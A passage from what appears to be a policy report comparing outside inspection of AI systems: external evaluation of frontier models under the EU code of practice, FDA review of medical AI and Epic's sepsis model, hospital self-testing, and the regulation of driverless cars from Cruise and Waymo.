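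The code's chapter on safety asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such models, in addition to running their own tests. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. It is also excused if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

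The exception for companies that search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one is fair, because evaluators are scarce and a small company might otherwise be unable to release a model when a few of them are busy. But a search may also fail because the company offers poor terms or too little time. The largest developers would struggle to claim this exception in good faith, since METR, Apollo and SecureBio already work with some of them. The exception for similar models is harder for outsiders to check because the company makes the comparison itself.

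The code's signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duty on external evaluation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. Signing gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

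The Commission can now check these claims without the developer's consent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. A developer cannot lawfully refuse a valid demand from the Commission, although it can end a voluntary arrangement with METR.

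No fine, sales restriction or compulsory evaluation under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and the threat of an evaluation may persuade companies to cooperate in private. Officials are at least preparing. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents were on the agenda for a September meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate.

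The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over some AI products, including those built on a developer's own general-purpose model. AI Office staff can enter premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. These powers resemble what critics wanted for the evaluators at OpenAI, but they cover only premises within the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work elsewhere. The Omnibus also requires the office to have adequate resources but doesn't specify a budget or staffing level.

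### Whether the duty or the inspectors should come first

The Act does not require outside assessment in most areas, at least at first, partly because certifiers' experience was mainly in product safety, according to its preamble. The Commission may later require assessment by notified bodies for the other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, but it must consider whether those bodies have enough capacity. This caution is understandable, but it could prolong a shortage of capacity, because firms have little reason to build more until the law requires certificates.

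A definite future duty seems to work better. In October 2026, more than a year before the rules for biometric systems apply, the British standards and certification company BSI launched commercial schemes for assessing AI. The schemes cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models, and risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). They are voluntary and are not a designation under the Act, and customer demand may also have played a part. But one would expect this kind of investment if companies were preparing for the law.

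TÜV-Verband wants to go further and have independent bodies test powerful AI models before they go on sale. Its members do not yet have METR's experience with such models. Setting a fixed date for this testing several years away, and starting with a few of the riskiest systems, would give them a reason to hire specialists and time to train them.

The age of the technology explains little about which systems need outside inspection under the Act. Banks were using statistical software to score borrowers decades before the Commission proposed the law in 2021, yet credit scoring is self-certified. New medical AI needs a notified body because an earlier law had created inspectors for medical devices. The EU extended outside inspection mainly where it already had inspectors, which supports both the legal explanation and the shortage explanation.

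The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have tied the new dates to the arrival of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead, which lets inspectors and companies plan. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, every provider putting a new biometric system on the market will need a notified body at once, and the EU will have to find enough of these bodies or postpone the duty again.

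## Medical AI in American hospitals

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the work that Europe gives to notified bodies. Its staff decide whether a company can sell, for example, software that finds tumours in scans. The FDA has reviewed such products since 1995, so medical devices are one of the oldest regulated uses of AI. If inspection improves as a technology ages, the inspection of medical AI should have improved.

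### From Pap smears to 1,614 authorisations

The first entry on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is dated September 29, 1995. The agency approved AutoPap that day, according to its *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996). AutoPap rechecked cervical smears that laboratory staff had already examined. The FDA approved a competing product, PAPNET, that November after a panel of outside experts recommended it, according to the agency's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996).

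The panel was harder to satisfy when Neopath, AutoPap's maker, wanted the machine to read slides before any human did. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that in September 1996 the panel recommended against this and asked for more prospective studies, which follow new cases instead of reusing old records. Neopath returned with data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The FDA appears to have approved the wider use in May 1998. Although AutoPap was new, its inspection was more demanding than most of the AI inspections in the earlier cases.

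The list has since grown to 1,614 authorisations as of June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and about three-quarters of the total are in radiology. Because the FDA lists new versions separately, the total represents roughly 1,200 different products. About a quarter of the entries are for imaging systems, mostly scanners with AI built in.

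The typical review has become lighter over the same period. The share of devices on the list that went through one of the FDA's two more demanding routes fell from 26 per cent in the years up to 2015 to 3 per cent since 2023.

### Comparison with an earlier device

All the others used a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer names a similar device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and submits evidence that the new one is "substantially equivalent." A new kind of device with low to moderate risk has no predicate, so it goes through a fuller review called De Novo, which also creates a category that later products can use. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the route AutoPap took, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

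In 2018, for example, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise software that looks for a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts the stroke team. By June 2026 the FDA had granted 85 more clearances in the category this created, for products from 27 groups of manufacturers. Follow-on products like these explain much of the shift towards lighter reviews. The 50th product of its kind raises fewer new questions than the first, and repeating the full review each time would waste the agency's staff time.

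Small differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons, which is the weakness of this approach. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traced a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) back to devices that contained no AI. Comparing a trained model with such a device provides little evidence of how well the model performs on patients unlike those in its training data.

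Lin and colleagues read the public summaries of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023 and found that 47 per cent did not state what kind of study the manufacturer had done. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported any effect on patients' health. Where a summary gave a sample size, the median was 300. Nine per cent reported whether the device worked equally well for different groups of patients, such as men and women, though this share rose from 3 per cent before 2021 to 19 per cent afterwards.

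Radiology has the most experience with AI, but its evidence is limited too. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined 717 devices and found prospective tests for 5 per cent and tests with a human operator for 8 per cent. Radiologists normally use these devices alongside their own judgement, so a test of the software alone leaves out the radiologist's contribution.

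These figures come from public summaries, which omit confidential material that the FDA's reviewers see. The counts also depend on definitions. Sivakumar and colleagues found clinical testing for 29 per cent of radiology devices, while another study that Alshahrani cites found clinical performance studies for 56 per cent of AI devices generally. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the public record, which is often too sparse to compare them.

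Software also changes after the review. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* dates the first radiology measurement software with such a plan to February 2023, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. These plans resemble the EU's exemption for planned changes and rely just as heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Nobody has a good count of how many manufacturers use them.

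### Private reviewers with little work

Since 1997 the FDA has also been able to accredit private organisations to do the main review of some lower-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, which sends its recommendation to the FDA for a final decision. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* lists nine accredited organisations. One of them, Scarlet, is also a notified body in Europe and specialises in medical software.

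The nine organisations do very few reviews. The FDA accepted 67 of their submissions in the 2025 fiscal year, and two organisations handled 65 of them. The other seven have completed fewer than five reviews in every year since October 2022. 510k Database's *Third-Party Review*, an unofficial count, puts the scheme's share of all 510(k) applications since 1980 at about 2 per cent.

This is some evidence against the idea that a shortage of inspectors holds inspection back, but it is limited because the scheme excludes many devices and most of the nine are not AI specialists. A manufacturer may also see little point in paying a private firm when the FDA still has to review the file.

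The results also suggest why the FDA's second review is useful. Between October 2022 and March 2026, the FDA closed 233 applications that private organisations had reviewed. The reviewers had recommended clearance for all 233. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and most of the remaining 21 ended when the applicant withdrew or the agency deleted the file. Reviewers that recommend clearance every time for three and a half years need supervision. Still, the unanimous recommendations may be less suspicious than they look, because manufacturers can fix problems or give up before the reviewer sends anything to the FDA.

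### Hospital software that needs no review

Much of the AI in hospitals never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Programs for billing and scheduling are exempt. So is software that advises doctors and nurses, if it meets four conditions:

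1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision or gives that person recommendations.
4. It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

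The last condition reasonably separates a reference book from a machine that makes the decision. It is harder to apply to a model that combines dozens of measurements into one score, because a busy nurse cannot tell from a list of inputs whether the score is right.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, the agency had generally classified software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of several options. Under the new guidance, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure. The next day, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

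Lawyers who advise device companies disagree about how much this changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that most of the old policy survives and reports no fundamental shift. Covington's reading seems more accurate for hospitals, since software that analyses scans still needs review. How the FDA made the change is more troubling. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual to make revisions of this size without asking for public comment. According to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*, the agency had formally defended some of the abandoned positions only a year earlier.

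### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of hospital AI that outsiders tested only after deployment is a tool for predicting sepsis, dangerous organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018 without FDA clearance. The tool calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

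*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the scores of Epic's model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays in 2018 and 2019. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

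Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent), even though it produced alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, according to a summary by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

Part of the gap arose because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was "imprecise" and not the one that matters to patients. The criticism is fair, because a billing code records what a hospital charged for, often long after a warning would have helped.

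The model's results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside studies. In April 2020, early in the pandemic and before its own study came out, Michigan switched off the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

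Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patient data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But false alarms remained common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's settings could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

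The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives. All four health systems had also trained it on local data first, so a hospital that skips this step may do worse. Still, outside testing seems to have helped, because the new version corrected weaknesses that researchers had found in the old one. For example, the old version used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it sometimes alerted doctors to an infection they were already treating. But the first large test came three years after release, and a comparable test of the replacement again took more than three years. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

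The stroke software described above and Epic's sepsis model both appeared in 2018 and went into the same kinds of hospital. Reviewers examined the stroke software before it was sold, but hospitals that bought the sepsis model relied on Epic's own claims. Sepsis tools are harder to evaluate, because doctors agree less readily about when sepsis begins than about a blocked artery, and this explains a little of the difference. But the FDA authorised another company's sepsis tool in 2024, so such products can be reviewed.

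Law is the better explanation, though partly because of how it was enforced. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that issues sepsis alerts as an example of a medical device, but the agency does not appear to have required Epic to seek clearance.

### Which hospitals test their own models

When the FDA does not review medical software, the hospital is often the only check on the software's maker. A hospital that tests a product it has bought is doing roughly what standards bodies call a second-party audit. The hospital has good reason to want accurate results, but nobody outside it checks how well it did the testing.

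In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of these, 61 per cent tested the models for accuracy with their own data and 44 per cent tested them for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and those that had built their own models.

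The next year's survey showed some progress. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The share of users that tested all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 per cent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 per cent for bias. The averages hide large differences:

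| Type of hospital (2024) | Uses predictive AI | Users testing all or most models for accuracy | Users testing all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |

Hospital groups' lead over independent hospitals in accuracy testing grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, because testing became more common among the groups and slightly less common among independent hospitals. The decline at independent hospitals may be chance, since fewer than 200 of those in the sample used predictive AI. But if time alone spread inspection, independent hospitals should have begun to catch up.

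The true level of testing is probably lower than these figures. Only about half the hospitals invited to take part in 2024 replied, usually through their head of information technology, and nobody checked the answers or asked how good the tests were. Another 15 per cent of users did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21 per cent did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

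Small hospitals have understandable reasons for not testing the models they use. A rural hospital with 20 beds may have no data scientist and too few sepsis cases to test a model properly, and it probably bought the software with its records system. Making each hospital run its own study would be expensive and often useless. But Epic's scores vary between hospitals, so small hospitals cannot simply trust a result from a large university hospital either.

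### The plan for assurance laboratories

Shared testing could solve this problem, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed to organise it. CHAI is a nonprofit that grew out of a group of large hospital systems and universities, including Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, and its early members included Microsoft and Google. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, several CHAI leaders and two federal health officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test models on patient records from different places and share the results, so that a small hospital could see how a product had performed on patients like its own. In October 2024 CHAI published a draft scheme for certifying the laboratories, which would have required them to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

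By then the plan had attracted strong opposition. The institutions best able to run a laboratory were the big academic hospitals, some of which develop AI products or invest in companies that do. Start-ups feared that they would have to pay potential competitors for approval and show them how their products worked. House Republicans pressed the FDA on the same point in 2024 and warned that the arrangement could favour large companies.

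The laboratories had a real conflict of interest, and disclosure alone would not have removed it. Barring laboratories from testing products that competed with their owners' would have solved most of the problem. The claim that shared testing hurts small companies is less convincing. A start-up now has to satisfy each hospital separately, which is easier for a company with a large sales department, and one widely accepted test could save the start-up money.

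The network never became the proposed national system, and no federal rule has required anyone to use it. Health officials in the Trump administration distanced themselves from CHAI in 2025.

In June 2025 CHAI announced a partnership with a more established inspector, the Joint Commission. This nonprofit accredits most American hospitals and sends surveyors to them. In their first guidance, published in September 2025, the partners asked hospitals to set up a body responsible for AI, tell patients when AI affects their care, monitor how well tools work after installation, and report safety problems confidentially. They planned to follow this with more detailed handbooks and a voluntary certificate.

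The Joint Commission's guidance covers how a hospital manages AI but largely does not examine the models. This approach is cheaper than a laboratory, and a surveyor already in the building could ask to see the results of a hospital's own tests, but it does not help hospitals that cannot run tests. The Joint Commission has unusual influence because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation as proof that a hospital meets federal standards. Few hospitals could refuse to test AI if accreditation required it, but the guidance is voluntary.

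### Fees and staff at the FDA

The FDA pays for its device reviews partly with fees from manufacturers. These are the standard rates for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) application | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo application | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
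| Yearly registration of a site | $13,785 | Waiver possible in hardship |

The application fees are about 10 per cent higher than a year earlier. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue from all device fees at $418 million, before adjustments for inflation and other factors. AI devices account for a small part of this. If all 335 AI devices authorised in 2025 had paid the new standard 510(k) fee, the total would have been $9.6 million. The fees cover only part of the cost of the reviews, and Congress also gives the agency tax money.

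Manufacturers pay for their own inspection here, as employers do in New York, but they cannot choose a lenient FDA reviewer, and the agency keeps the fee even if it refuses the application. Industry still has some influence over the system. Every five years, it negotiates with the FDA over the fees and the targets for how quickly the agency must decide, and Congress must approve the deal. The targets protect companies from long delays but put pressure on reviewers when applications increase faster than staff.

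At the start of 2025, the FDA's device centre employed more than 2,000 people, only some of whom reviewed applications. That February the Trump administration dismissed many recently hired FDA employees, including people who worked on AI-enabled devices, and within days it asked some of the device reviewers to come back. In late March it announced that it would cut about 3,500 more jobs across the agency, and dismissal notices went out on April 1. The health department said the cuts would spare reviewers, but the cuts included support staff the reviewers relied on.

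Authorisations of AI devices rose by 43 per cent that year, to their highest level yet, so the cuts did not stop the agency from clearing products. The totals do not show whether reviewers had less time for each device. The present fee agreement expires in September 2027. The FDA and manufacturers agreed in principle on its successor in March 2026, according to *MDUFA VI*, a guide for the industry (Chen, 2026).

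## Driverless cars in America and Europe

The FDA reviews many medical AI products before sale, but the American National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve ordinary cars before sale. European authorities must approve every type of car before anyone can buy it. Driverless cars allow a fairly clean comparison of the two approaches, because the technology is about equally old on both continents but the rules are nearly opposite.

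### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s. NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts, each maker declares that its cars meet them, and the agency tests a sample after sale. None of the standards covers how well software drives. As NHTSA (2025) explained in a proposed rule, a company can generally add a self-driving system to a compliant car without asking the agency.

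A car without a steering wheel or brake pedal needs federal permission, because federal safety standards were written for cars with human drivers. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 such vehicles per maker each year. According to Carrier Management (2026), the agency has spent years reviewing several petitions without acting on them. General Motors filed one in 2018 and another in 2022, but withdrew both.

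Federal supervision mostly begins after something has gone wrong. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems. NHTSA can then investigate and press for a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. When the Senate Commerce Committee asked what rules ensure that these cars are safe, the nominee to lead NHTSA cited makers' duty to report a dangerous defect and begin a recall within five days of having reason to believe it exists. That duty depends on the maker recognising the defect and admitting it.

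Some states add their own permits, though many require much less than California. There, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. The state's utilities commission decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, expand into more of the state. Waymo then had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

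### Approval before sale in Europe

In the European Union, a maker needs type approval, which is official permission to sell a particular design. The EU adopted detailed rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, and the procedure has five main steps:

1. The maker applies to one member state's approval authority and describes the system, the conditions it can drive in, and the evidence that it is safe.
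2. A technical service, usually a private testing company that the authority has designated, examines this evidence, audits how the maker manages safety, and tests the vehicle on tracks and roads.
3. The authority grants or refuses approval.
4. The maker certifies that each vehicle it builds matches the approved design, and the authority checks production.
5. The maker reports safety problems after sale, and authorities can test vehicles in use and order recalls.

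Other member states must recognise the approval but can still decide where driverless vehicles may operate. Software updates that affect the approved features need further approval. Technical services are outside organisations, whereas American aviation regulators delegate some checks to aircraft makers' own employees. But the maker pays the technical service and chooses which country to apply in, which gives both the service and the country's regulator a reason to be accommodating.

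Approval before sale has failed badly in the past. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. European authorities and the American environmental agency, which checks emissions before sale, had approved the cars. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The EU responded with a 2018 law requiring more checks on cars already in use. A driverless car could also perform better on a familiar test track than in traffic, so inspectors need to keep checking after approval.

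Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, a vehicle needs the transport secretary's authorisation as self-driving in addition to type approval. The safety standard for authorisation must be at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act also provides for government inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then.

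The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a maker must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is acceptably safe for a given use. The rules also require credible simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

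One of the two regulations falls under an agreement between countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before early 2027. The United States belongs instead to a parallel agreement, which covers the other regulation and is compatible with self-certification.

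### Cruise's crash in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. More than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it at the meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise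 had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. It obtained the complete video ten days after the first meeting and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

An inspector with a right to the original records could have established the main facts in a day or two:

| Record | What an inspector could have learned |
|---|---|
| Complete video | The car moved again after stopping and dragged the woman |
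| The car's logs | The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying still |
| The software, run in simulation | Whether the rest of the fleet would do the same |
| Internal messages | Who knew about the dragging before the meetings |

The regulators waited for Cruise to explain its own failure. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, but Cruise had hired Exponent, and the findings appeared only in January 2024. Cruise had already recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to correct the software.

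Cruise later paid penalties of $112,500 to the California utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were tiny for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

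Access to the records would have exposed the omission but not prevented the crash. Inspectors might have found the fault earlier by testing what the car did after a collision, but only if they had thought to test for a person trapped underneath it. The simplest remedy is to require companies to hand over the original video and logs after every crash that injures someone. This would cost little and not delay any launch.

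### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo has a much better record than Cruise. It gives more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune covered in November, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The company did this analysis itself and chose which human drivers to compare against. Outsiders can check part of it, because NHTSA publishes crash reports. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles of driving and reached a similar conclusion, finding 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Moderate errors in the comparison would not remove a difference this large.

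The evidence about deaths is much weaker because deaths are rare. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet were only as safe as humans, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be about e^(−0.0000000109*n*), which falls to 5 per cent at 275 million miles, close to what Waymo has driven. But Waymo's cars had been involved in fatal crashes by 2025, apparently through other drivers' fault, so whether its record is free of deaths depends on which deaths are counted. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, mostly on city streets.

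On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

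Waymo then issued two recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for how they respond to people directing traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Carscoops reported that one of the recalls still had no fix on November 30.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about prior approval. California had let these cars onto freeways despite having some of the strictest permit rules in America, but it could also restrict them there without stopping service on city streets. Crash statistics gave little warning, because a car can drive into a work zone many times before it hits anyone.

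### The audits that Waymo commissioned

Waymo has also invited outside inspection. In 2024 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had also audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff at a distance help cars in ambiguous situations, and its process for building its safety case. The audits took several months, according to a company statement quoted by CleanTechnica (2025).

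These audits covered how Waymo manages safety, not how well a particular version of the software drives. EVMagz reports that the criteria for remote assistance included best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Waymo chose the auditor and the subjects, and no regulator required it to act on the findings. Even so, an outside company examined evidence that the public cannot see, which American law did not require.

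Later events show how many questions such an audit can leave unanswered. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an officer needed nearly a minute to switch off the self-driving system and move the car. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or over 40 vehicles each. That may be enough if cars rarely need help, but an emergency can affect many cars at once.

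That July, federal officials told all developers to stop their cars from interfering with emergency services, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. TÜV SÜD may still have been right, because a company with a sound training programme can have cars that sometimes block the road.

### The federal programme that would have used outside assessors

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. To apply, companies would have submitted an independent assessment of their safety case, their compliance with industry standards, and their policies. The assessor would have checked, among other things, whether simulation tools were accurate, whether remote staff had too many vehicles to watch, and whether managers encouraged employees to report problems. Participants would then have reported regularly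 to NHTSA, which planned to publish much of the information.

The agency would have treated the assessment as advice. It stated that acceptance would "not be an assurance of safety" because no available test could determine whether a self-driving system was safe.

Still, the programme covered the right subjects. The proposal named road construction as something even the best systems could fail to handle, and applicants would have had to explain how their cars recognised construction equipment and people directing traffic. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned very similar situations. An assessor could have asked Waymo for evidence that its software worked, although a written explanation would not have corrected the software.

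Carmakers objected strongly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), whose members make most cars sold in America, doubted that independent bodies could do the assessments and asked who would qualify. It wanted carmakers to certify their own safety cases, as they do their brakes. It also objected to filing quarterly reports, having to disclose confidential details about sensors, and having to report traffic violations even when police had issued no ticket.

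The complaint about reporting has some merit, since a long list of trivial speeding incidents could make the serious ones harder to find. The doubt about assessors was also reasonable, because standards for judging safety cases were still developing. But TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme that same year, so at least one company was willing to try. Letting makers certify their own safety cases would have removed the independent check.

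NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency expected "minimal" participation and cited concerns about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, had wanted NHTSA to make the programme mandatory.

NHTSA had also weakened companies' reasons to join AV STEP. The program would have made it easier to get exemptions for cars without human controls, but in June 2025 the agency announced a faster version of its ordinary exemption process. It is now rewriting its standards and says companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes. With so little to gain, few companies would probably have volunteered for inspection, even with lighter reporting requirements.

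The Trump administration is working on standards for how driverless cars behave, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. These standards would fill the largest gap in federal law. But a related plan to measure how well the systems perform is at the "pre-rule stage", with no proposal imminent, according to the law firm Sidley. Unless Congress changes the law, makers would certify their own compliance with any new standard.

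### Staff at the safety agency

A regulator that acts mainly after crashes needs enough people to investigate them. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) puts the agency's staff at a reported 554 in January 2026, down 30 per cent from a peak of 790 in 2024. These employees are also responsible for every other kind of vehicle, fuel economy and road safety campaigns.

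Very few of NHTSA's staff specialise in driverless cars. Senator Maria Cantwell said the office responsible for automation at one point had only four people, according to Transportation Today's *Congress members warn 'gutting' NHTSA puts Americans at risk*. Its present size is unclear. In June 2025 NHTSA said it was strengthening the office and still had the staff for all safety-critical work (Carrier Management, 2025). The agency also disputed a congressman's claim that it had lost as much as 35 per cent of its expert staff that year.

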